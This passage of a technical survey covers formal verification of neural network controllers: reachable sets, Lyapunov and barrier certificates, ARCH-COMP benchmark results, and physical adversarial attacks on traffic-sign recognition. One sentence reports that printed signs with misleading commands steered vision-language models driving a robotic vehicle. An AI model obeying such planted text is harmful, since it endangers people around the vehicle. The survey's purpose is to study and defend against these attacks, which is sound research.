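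### Sets that keep more information

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early tools passed bounds on the network to a separate program for the dynamics and often produced large errors. Later tools reduce these errors partly by using richer sets than boxes.

A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number β between −1 and 1. Two variables can share a β. In the cart example, a zonotope can represent x = β and u = −β, so the next state is 0.5β and the bound is exact. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the βs can also multiply each other, so the sets can have curved edges.

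NNV uses star sets, which are like zonotopes except that any list of linear inequalities can constrain the βs. A star set can therefore represent any bounded convex region with flat sides, and splitting a ReLU into its two cases only adds an inequality.

Most physical models are differential equations, because the system keeps moving between the controller's decisions. The controller typically picks a new action every tenth of a second or so and holds it until the next. A verification tool has to bound the motion in between. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach do this with Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. To bound the network's output, CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. Another tool, immrax, propagates intervals or polytopes and also bounds the network with CROWN.

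### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from a goal or an unsafe region and finds the states that lead there. In the cart example without an attacker, the states that land in [−0.1, 0.1] after one step form the interval [−0.2, 0.2].

Disturbances split this question in two, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. The verifier can ask which states are certain to reach a set, or which states may reach it. If the attacker can shift observations by 0.1, the cart is certain to land in [−0.1, 0.1] from any state in [−0.1, 0.1], and may land there from any state in [−0.3, 0.3]. For a goal, the verifier needs states that are certain to reach it, so its approximation can omit some of these states but cannot include any others. For an unsafe region, it needs every state that may reach it, so its approximation can include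 extra states but cannot omit any of these.

Running a network backwards is difficult because its weight matrices may have no inverse and a ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero. Everett and colleagues instead first ignore the network and find a box containing every state from which some permitted control reaches the goal. They then compute linear bounds on the network over that box and keep the states that reach the goal under every control between the bounds.

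*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works backward from a target, using linear programs to compute approximate sets that contain every state leading to it. Refining these sets with constraints from several steps reduced the error at the last step from 21.96 to 2.74 and increased the running time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

A verifier can also combine forward and backward sets. If every state the system can be in after five steps must reach the goal within five more, the verifier has covered ten steps, while each calculation has accumulated errors over at most five. The FABRIC algorithm combines both directions for nonlinear dynamics, and Akinwande and colleagues report that it improves on existing reachability methods.

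### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, the yearly contest for closed-loop verifiers, had four entrants in this category in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The organisers ran all four on the same server, on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took to prove some of the specifications.

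| System | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | Unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
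| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | 227.2, smaller initial set | Unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | – | Unknown |

Ten of the 12 benchmarks were settled by at least one tool, counting an aircraft collision-avoidance task for which the tools used a simple fixed rule for the pilot's response. Some of the answers were counterexamples, which showed violations of the specifications for an airplane model with 12 states and for a second double-pendulum controller that the benchmark labels "more robust". The tool immrax returned answers to six questions, under the assumption that the controller updates continuously.

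Neither CartPole nor docking was fully solved. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial range of each variable to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume.

In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear limit for the failures. The initial set is also very close to breaking the limit. At the corner of the set where the spacecraft is nearest and fastest, its speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so a two percent error is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of initial speeds was half as wide.

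Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) reported better results than the year before from five tools, including NNV. Between 2025 and 2026, the set of solved questions hardly changed. The main gain was that JuliaReach became faster; for example, its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes. The networks in these benchmarks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

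### Training a controller for tight reachable sets

The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same task, a standard one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, but it agrees with experience from certified training of classifiers.

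*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) includes reachable sets in the training loss. At every training step, CROWN computes the sets for the whole horizon. The loss penalises their distance from the goal, their overlap with obstacles and their volume, and gradient descent adjusts the policy to reduce these penalties.

One policy steered a unicycle with three state variables past two obstacles to a goal in 24 steps. Another flew a simulated quadrotor with six state variables past two obstacles in 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. In both cases the computed sets avoided the obstacles, which proves that the policy avoids them from every state in the initial set.

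A separate unicycle experiment compared two policies, one trained with a high weight on volume and the other with a low weight. Their simulated trajectories were almost identical, but the first policy had much tighter computed sets, so the higher weight had mainly reduced looseness in the bounds. The penalties do not guarantee success, so the finished policy still needs to be checked. The tests used simple models and no sensor noise.

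### Branch and bound over the whole loop

Step-by-step methods usually enclose the states after each step in a new box or other simple shape, discarding information about how those states depended on the initial ones. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead build one computational graph with a copy of the policy and the dynamics for every time step. Their verifier, CLIPPER, can propagate linear bounds from the last state back to the first, so terms can cancel across time steps as well as across layers.

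CLIPPER first computes a box for each step, which is quick, and uses the tighter calculation where the boxes fail to prove the property. If that fails too, it can split the initial states, the states at a later step, or a neuron. With the same number of pieces, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in two tests.

The researchers used ARCH-COMP benchmarks but replaced the differential equations with discrete steps, so the times can't be compared with those above. These are the eight specifications that hold in the discrete versions.

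| System | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | Not proved |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
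| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not proved | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | Not proved |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications and CORA five. The paper's headline figure of ten solved instances out of 12 includes four false specifications, for which CLIPPER only computed reachable sets. CORA was faster on the three systems that turn, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and is subject to wrapping.

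On these benchmarks, CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split. The unicycle's controller has 500 hidden neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from the equations of motion. In image classification, by contrast, unstable neurons are the main obstacle.

The balance may change when a controller works from images. Akinwande and colleagues also tested an emergency-braking system in which a second network generates the camera image from the distance to an obstacle. An earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of them, it was enough to know that drag slows the car even if the network never brakes, so bounding the network settled only the other 11.

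### The assumed model and the finite horizon

A reachable set is only as reliable as the system model used to compute it. If a push of u actually moved the cart by 2.1u instead of 0.5u, the next state would be −1.1x and the cart would swing further from its target at every step. The proof would still be correct for the 0.5u model, but it would not apply to this cart. A verifier can allow for a range of values or add a bounded disturbance, but somebody has to choose the range or bound, and larger choices make the reachable sets larger.

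Small modelling choices can change whether a system meets its specification. One ARCH-COMP specification requires a pendulum to stay within a certain range of angles between 0.5 and 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that this holds with a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. If the controller updates continuously, as in immrax, a simulation from one corner of the initial set violates the specification. The specification also fails in the discrete version that Akinwande and colleagues used.

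These proofs also cover only a limited time. The cruise-control proof shows that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, but it does not rule out a collision after that. Covering a longer period takes more computation and gives errors more time to grow. The time limit no longer applies if a computed set falls inside the one before it. In one of Chaudhury and colleagues' unicycle experiments, the set after 23 steps lay inside the set after 22, so in that model the vehicle can never leave the earlier set once it has entered.

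## Controllers in closed loop: proving stability and safety for all time

Reachable sets usually cover a fixed number of steps. To prove something about a controller for all time, a verifier needs an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves. If every state in the set leads back into the set after one step, the system stays there forever, so the verifier only has to check one step. Control engineers often find such sets with a Lyapunov function, which is analogous to energy.

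### Energy that always falls

Write g(x) for the state that follows x under the controller, and x* for the target state, where g(x*) = x*. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), with 0 < κ < 1

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1 percent of that value within 44 steps, and as V goes to zero the state approaches the target. The region of attraction contains all starting states from which the system converges to the target. Computing this region exactly is rarely possible, but a Lyapunov function can certify part of it.

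The controller from the previous section halves the cart's distance x from the target at each step. V = x² then falls to a quarter of its previous value, so it satisfies the condition for any κ up to 0.75.

A neural network can represent V for more complicated systems. Some designs guarantee that V is positive. If φ is any network and c a positive number, for example, then

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + c·‖x − x*‖

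is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The verifier then only has to check that V falls.

The verifier has to check this on a box, and a box is usually not invariant. Suppose the state has two variables, the next state is (2·x2, 0), and V = x1² + 9·x2². At every step, V falls to at most 4/9 of its previous value. But the state (0, 1), on the edge of the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], moves to (2, 0), which is outside the region the verifier checked.

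The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues solves this by certifying only the part of the box B where V is below some level ρ. For every state x in B, the verifier has to prove that

either V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ

The certified set S = { x in B : V(x) < ρ } is invariant. For any x in S, V(x) is below ρ, so the first alternative must hold. The next state is therefore in B, and its V is at most (1 − κ)·V(x), which is below ρ, so the next state is also in S. The same argument applies at every later step, so V keeps falling and S lies inside the region of attraction.

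In the example, ρ = 2.25 works. If V is below 2.25, then x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next x1 lies between −1 and 1. A larger ρ certifies a larger region but makes the condition harder to satisfy.

The condition consists of inequalities joined by "and" and "or", as in other verification problems. The verifier bounds the controller, the equations of motion and V together, and splits the box if neither alternative holds throughout it. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. A common rule is to split along the coordinate i with the largest product of |a_i| and the box's width in that coordinate, where a·x + b is the linear lower bound.

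### Checking the cart

For the cart, the change in V over one step is x²/4 − x², or −0.75·x². On the box [0.5, 1], it is at most −0.1875. Suppose the verifier bounds the two terms separately with intervals.

| Box | V after the step, at most | V before the step, at least | Change in V, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.141 | 0.25 | −0.109 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.3125 |

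On the whole box, the bound does not rule out V staying the same, so the check is inconclusive. This is the dependence problem again, because the calculation combines x = 1 in one term with x = 0.5 in the other. Splitting the box once is enough to prove that V strictly decreases on both halves.

The same method fails near the target. On a box [l, u] with l above zero, the interval bound proves a decrease only if u is less than 2l, so the boxes must shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. If each box's upper end is 1.5 times its lower end, six boxes cover the range from 0.1 to 1 and 18 cover the range from 0.001 to 1, but no finite number reaches zero. A box that contains the target always fails, because the interval bound cannot rule out that V is zero before the step and positive after it.

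Verifiers therefore treat a small region around the target separately, for example by allowing a small tolerance. One of the tutorial's code examples sets κ to 0.1 and requires V after the step to be less than 0.9·V + 0.000001. This proves that V eventually falls to 0.00001 or arbitrarily close to it, because at that value the tolerance cancels the required decrease. It does not prove convergence to the target itself.

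The other option is to exclude the region and prove that the system ends up in it. The tutorial does this for continuous time, where the state follows the differential equation ẋ = f(x, π(x)) and π is the controller. The verifier checks that V decreases over time wherever its value is between two levels c1 and c2, and that the motion does not point out of the box anywhere on its edge where V ≤ c2. Every trajectory that starts in the box with V ≤ c2 then reaches the smaller set V ≤ c1 in finite time and stays there.

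In continuous time, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), so the verifier has to bound the gradient of a network as well as its output. It adds the steps of the chain rule to the computational graph and bounds them in the usual way.

### Disturbances

A persistent disturbance makes an excluded region unavoidable. Suppose an attacker can shift the cart's observed position by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.1, so that the next state is 0.5·(x − δ). At x = 0, the attacker can push the cart away from the target, so no Lyapunov function can decrease there.

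The tutorial weakens the condition to allow for this:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(δ)

Here ψ bounds how much the disturbance can add to V. If ψ(δ) never exceeds ν, and ν/κ ≤ ρ, then V stays at or below ρ once it is there, because (1 − κ)·ρ + ν is at most ρ. As before, the verifier must also show that the next state stays in the box.

For the cart, 0.25·(x − δ)² is at most 0.5·x² + 0.5·δ², so the condition holds with κ = 0.5 and ψ(δ) = 0.5·δ², which is at most 0.005. The smallest level that works is ρ = 0.01, or a distance of 0.1 from the target. The exact reachable sets in the previous section also shrink towards this distance. The verifier treats δ as an additional input, so each disturbance variable adds a dimension to the box.

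### Barrier functions and contraction

Safety does not require convergence. A barrier function h is negative on every unsafe state, and the states with h ≥ 0 form the set to be proved invariant. In continuous time, the condition on that set is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x), with α > 0

So h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never becomes negative. For example, if a vehicle approaches a wall at a speed equal to its remaining distance h, then h falls at rate h, which satisfies the condition with α = 1. The vehicle keeps getting closer but never hits the wall.

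A control barrier function requires only that some permitted control satisfies the inequality at each state. For many physical systems the inequality is linear in the control, so the verifier needs to check only the extreme values of the control. The proof shows that a safe control always exists, but not that a particular neural controller will pick one. A separate program can use h to override the controller when it picks an unsafe control.

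In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound h, its gradient and the equations of motion with linear functions. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes, because the condition usually links several coordinates. On each simplex they try to prove the condition, then its opposite. If both attempts fail, they split the simplex at its longest edge.

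The table below compares the paper's method with dReal, a solver that decides logical formulas containing functions such as sines and exponentials. Each row is a different benchmark, and both methods checked the same network. The paper gives no dReal time for the last two benchmarks.

| Layer sizes of the network | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
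| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

Four of the networks are the same size, yet one took about 1,300 times as long as another. The time depends at least as much on the dynamics and on how narrowly the condition holds as on network size. Vertovec and colleagues found that the mesh had to be finest where the barrier function or the condition was close to zero.

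A contraction certificate proves that any two trajectories approach each other, whatever their target. The cart is contracting, since two carts at x and y are half as far apart after one step. In general, the certificate uses a measure of distance that may vary with the state, and the verifier checks that one step shrinks the distance between x and any nearby state x + δ. Both x and δ are inputs, so the input box has twice as many dimensions as the state. The verifier first needs an invariant set, which a Lyapunov function can supply.

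### Learning the controller and the certificate together

A controller that works well may have no simple Lyapunov function, and a randomly chosen V will almost certainly fail the check. Most researchers therefore train the controller and V together. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained both on sampled states and used dReal to search for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. They added each such state to the training data and repeated the process until dReal found none.

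The solver limited the size of the networks. The early work with dReal used networks of two layers, and timings in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) suggest why. To check only that V was positive for an inverted pendulum, dReal took 0.06 seconds with two layers and 55 seconds with three, and it had not finished after an hour with four.

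In *Lyapunov-stable Neural-network Control* (2021), Dai and colleagues instead used mixed-integer programming. Such programs cannot represent smooth activations exactly and become slow on deep networks. In 2024 Yang and colleagues switched to bound propagation with α,β-CROWN and introduced the formulation based on a level ρ inside a box. Their method also covers output feedback, where the controller receives sensor readings rather than the full state.

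Training on counterexamples, like adversarial training of classifiers, does not tighten the bounds, so the trained networks can be hard to verify. According to the tutorial, it also tends to need specially designed initial weights.

Later in 2024, Shi and colleagues trained on the bounds themselves. Their training data consist of boxes that together cover the region of interest. For each box, the verifier computes a lower bound on the quantity that must be positive, and the loss is the amount by which this bound falls below zero. If training cannot reduce the loss on a box to zero, the program splits the box and adds both halves to the data.

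On the cart with κ = 0.1, the interval calculation on [0.5, 1] allows V to exceed its target by 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is the loss. After one split, the bounds on both halves satisfy the condition and the loss is zero. Without the split, training would have adjusted a controller that already worked.

For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues report that a model produced by certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. This result covers only one system, but it is consistent with results for image classifiers and for the robust navigation controller in ARCH-COMP.

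### Clipping away what is already proved

An inconclusive bound on a box often still proves the condition on part of the box, and splitting the box discards that information. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear bounds to remove the proven part before splitting further.

Suppose the verifier must prove that a quantity is positive on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], and has found that the quantity is at least x1 + x2 − 0.5. The minimum of this bound is −0.5, so the proof fails. But only states with x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 remain in doubt, and they form a triangle in one corner. Relaxed clipping replaces the box with the smallest box around the triangle, [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], which has a quarter of the area. For a single inequality, a short formula gives the new limits.

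Complete clipping uses the triangle itself. For a hidden neuron with input −x1 − x2, the input's lower bound is −2 on the original box, −1 on the clipped box and −0.5 on the triangle. Tighter bounds on hidden neurons improve every later calculation. The method adds the inequality to the bound with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for split neurons, and finds the best multiplier by sorting a list of candidate values. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

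Zhou and colleagues report up to 96 percent fewer subproblems on some benchmarks. In one comparison, their method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy. Clipping is now part of α,β-CROWN. Clipping also works with neuron splits, but it suits Lyapunov conditions well because their proofs rely heavily on splitting the input.

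### How the cost grows with dimension

Wei and colleagues use networks with a limited Lipschitz constant for both V and the controller. Multiplying V by a positive constant does not affect whether it is a valid Lyapunov function, so limiting its slope is less restrictive than it would be for a classifier. The limit also lets them bound the second and third derivatives of V, which improves the proof on each box.

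One way to bound the change in V over a box is to compute its value and slope at the centre and bound only the remaining curvature. For the cart on [0.5, 1], the change at the centre is −0.422. The slope there can add at most 0.281 and the curvature at most 0.047, so the change is at most −0.094, which proves that V decreases over the whole box without any need to split it. Halving the box cuts the curvature term to a quarter.

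The worst-case number of boxes is still exponential in the number n of state variables. For a required accuracy δ, it grows like (1/δ)ⁿ if only a Lipschitz constant is known, and like (1/δ)^(n/2) if the curvature is bounded. With eight state variables, making δ 100 times smaller multiplies the first figure by 10¹⁶ and the second by 10⁸.

The times below are for networks V with two layers. The verifier ran on a graphics processor and dReal on an ordinary one.

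| System | State variables | V positive | V falls | V falls, with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | About 989 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 0.3 s | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | About 107 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 0.4 s | 13.3 s | Over 4 h |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 0.8 s | 506 s | Over 6 h |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.1 s | 9.5 h | Over 12 h |

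dReal timed out on two of four runs for the pendulum and three of four for the third-order system, and its figures for both leave those runs out. The time for the decrease check rose steeply with the number of state variables, by a factor of 38 from four to six and a factor of 68 from six to eight, though the systems also differ in other ways.

Halving the Lipschitz limit of V reduced the robot arm's time to 5.1 hours. Wei and colleagues warn against reading this as a real gain. A flatter V has smaller differences to detect, so a fixed tolerance makes the check less precise.

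They also ran α,β-CROWN, which checked the pendulum's decrease condition in 4.4 seconds but stopped with invalid numbers or an internal error on the other five systems. These failures may come from how the problems were set up, since Li and colleagues have verified a planar quadrotor with the same tool.

Finite-horizon tools can handle systems with more state variables, such as the ARCH-COMP quadrotor with 12, because they follow only the states reachable from a small starting set. A Lyapunov proof has to cover the whole region it certifies.

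That region can be large. For the pendulum, with a varying torque and friction as disturbances, the certified region covered 72 percent of the state space considered. The method of Chang and colleagues reached 29 percent, and a classical controller designed from a linear approximation reached 23 percent. For the unicycle, the figures were 62, 44 and 51 percent, in the same order. In both cases the proof excludes a ball around the target, with radius 0.3 for the pendulum and 0.2 for the unicycle.

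### Controllers that are already fixed

An authority approving a manufacturer's controller cannot retrain it. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) therefore search for an invariant set without changing the controller.

A plain box is rarely invariant. If the state consists of a position and a velocity, states at the box's right-hand edge that are still moving right leave it at the next step. Song and colleagues fix a cube in new coordinates, then train an invertible network T, which maps the original states to those coordinates, until the system appears to stay in the cube. α,β-CROWN then checks that the map T(g(T⁻¹(z))) sends every point z of the cube back into the cube. If it does, the corresponding set of original states is invariant, whatever its shape. The proof needs no Lyapunov function, but it shows only that the system stays in the set, not that it converges.

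The method found invariant sets for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart with a pole and 5 for an aircraft that takes off vertically. The method of Yang and colleagues found none, but the comparison is weak because that method relies on adjusting the controller, and Song and colleagues prevented it from doing so.

The sizes of the sets are a more serious limitation. For the pendulum and the cart, they ranged from 3.7 to 150 percent of the volume that experts asked for. For the aircraft, which has six state variables, they were only 0.016 to 0.025 percent. Each variable alone covers a reasonable range, but the average set fills only about 0.3 percent of the smallest box around it, so it must be thin and slanted or curved. An operator who checks each variable separately against its range would accept many states outside the proven set.

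These proofs also cover only the moments at which the controller acts. To rule out an unsafe state in between, Song and colleagues enlarge the set by a bound on how far the system can move within one period. They leave that bound to standard methods.

### Errors in the model

Like a reachable set, an invariant set is only as reliable as the model behind it. If the model's error has a known limit, the proof can allow for it. Suppose a push on the cart has effect b·u, with b between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of exactly 0.5. The next state is (1 − b)·x, and V falls to (1 − b)²·V, which is at most 0.36·V. Because this expression is largest at one end of the range, checking b = 0.4 and b = 0.6 is enough. If the dependence on b is more complicated, the verifier can treat b as another input and split its range too, which adds a dimension.

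Wei and colleagues treat more general errors as a disturbance. If f is the true motion and f̂ the model, their method needs a function ε(x) that bounds ‖f − f̂‖ from above. The Lyapunov condition must then hold for every disturbance up to ε(x). They state that this does not certify an unknown system. If the bound ε holds with 99 percent confidence, so does the stability guarantee. Finding such a bound takes measurements of the real system, which they leave as a separate problem.

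## Evidence from physical tests and deployed systems

A robustness proof covers only a specified set of inputs. Outside a benchmark, an attacker may choose an input that isn't in the set, and the lighting, the camera and the rest of the system also affect the result. Physical tests can reveal such problems but cannot prove that none remain.

### Stickers on road signs

The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), the classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong class on every laboratory image and on 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. A certificate with a radius of 8/255 would not cover these images, because a black sticker on a red sign changes some colour values by far more than that.

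Researchers soon disagreed about whether such stickers would fool a car. A classifier receives a picture of one sign, but a car needs a detector that first finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) described an attack that places a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign.

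Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large test on commercial cars. They tested four vehicle models from leading brands against published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using publicly available networks. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network used to design the sticker, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent.

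One likely reason is that the cars' software stores each sign it detects until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack succeeds at each independently with probability 0.9, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 12 percent of the time. A fake sign has to fool the detector only once, so an attack that succeeds at each moment with probability 0.1 works 88 percent of the time. A network's error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk unless one also knows what the car does with the output.

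Physical tests of defences are usually small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars covered about 19 percent of a speed-limit sign. Four networks each classified photographs from four distances, and were right in 6 of 16 cases without the paper's defence and 12 of 16 with it. The researchers did not design the bars against the defended networks, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

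Some physical attacks use readable text rather than unusual pixel patterns. In *CHAI* (2025), printed signs with misleading commands changed the decisions of vision-language models driving a robotic vehicle.

### Are real attackers limited to small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on small perturbations did not address a real security problem. They looked for a system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter, since viewers will tolerate the cropping, and a spammer can write a new message from scratch.

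A pixel radius is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is hard to see, but it usually changes many colour values by a large amount. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for a radius of 0.3 by changing only the background around each digit, without limit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Another attack drew a random straight line across the image. It needed no access to the network's weights, and half the time it found an error within six attempts.

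The simplest attack leaves the input unchanged and relies on the network's ordinary errors, which robust training tends to increase. On CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 46 percent of unaltered images, compared with 9 percent for the same architecture with ordinary training. In a separate passage, Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed, arguing that errors matter more when attackers can find and repeat them easily, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present.

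If attacks always succeed against the ordinary network, and the certified network's accuracy under attack is only its certified 35 percent, the certified network would make fewer errors overall only if attackers had altered more than 51 percent of the inputs. For a radius of 2/255, where the loss of standard accuracy is smaller, the threshold is about 16 percent.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that small pixel changes do not match real threats well, but defend them as a first test, arguing that a network that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is convincing when the attacker controls the image file, since anyone who can crop or redraw an image can also make a small change to it. It is less convincing for stickers, because most of the sticker attacks on the commercial cars had no effect, even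 though the cars' networks would probably fail a test with small pixel changes, as nearly all ordinary networks do.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call robustness to small changes a "minimal requirement" where security is critical. They add that the same tools can handle other kinds of change, such as rotation, if the verifier treats the angle as an input and limits its range. This works only for changes that somebody can write as a formula. Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person", and an attacker could also fool a second network trained to judge similarity.

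The objection is weaker for controllers, because their inputs are often physical quantities and the radius can be set from a sensor's known accuracy. Worst-case analysis is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure.

### What a certificate tells its user

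Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but other research is relevant to each of their objections.

An input that an attacker has already changed can also have a certificate, a problem called "detection without distinction". Suppose an attacker moves the input of the two-input network from (0.2, 0) to (1.5, 0). The margin there is −0.5, so the network predicts the rival class. This wrong prediction has a valid certificate for every radius below 0.25, because the margin stays negative until x1 falls to 1.25.

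Mangal and colleagues had already described a way to avoid this problem. If attackers can move an input by at most ε, the system should accept only predictions certified for a radius of ε. The original input then lies inside the certified box around the altered one, so both get the same prediction. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 1.3, so the system would require a radius of 1.3 and reject the input.

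This rule works only if ε is known. It also lets an attacker force the system to reject an input by moving it to a point where the certificate fails. To rule this out, the network has to be robust within 2ε of the original input. A car also still has to choose an action after it rejects an image.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2026) addresses the same problem for patch attacks, which can change every pixel inside a small square but none outside it. Patches model a sticker much better than a pixel box does. Earlier methods of this kind masked parts of the image at many positions and certified the prediction if it never changed. If a patch on a certified image fooled the network, these methods could not certify the altered image, because one of the masks would cover the patch and restore the original class, so the predictions would disagree. MRCert uses this disagreement to recover the original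 class, then adds more masks to check that the recovered class is stable.

MRCert reached a certified accuracy of 35.1 percent on patched ImageNet photographs with a patch size of 16 pixels, where the best earlier method failed completely. The proof assumes that every image either is clean or carries one patch within the size limit. A square 16 pixels wide covers only about half a percent of a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

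Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification methods. The literature supports this objection, since published results mix box-shaped with ball-shaped perturbation sets, proofs with guarantees that hold at 99.9 percent confidence, and full test sets with samples of a few hundred images. Brau and colleagues note that different communities use the words "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. A network whose certificates are easy to compute but cover only tiny radii is certifiable but not robust. VNN-COMP compares verifiers under common rules, but its rankings do not help an engineer decide what radius an application needs.

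Users may trust the word "guaranteed" too much. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in one Lipschitz-based certifier that somebody could exploit by publishing a network for which the program computed far too small a Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 1.58, the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 test inputs that the program had declared robust. They wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof that rules out such errors.

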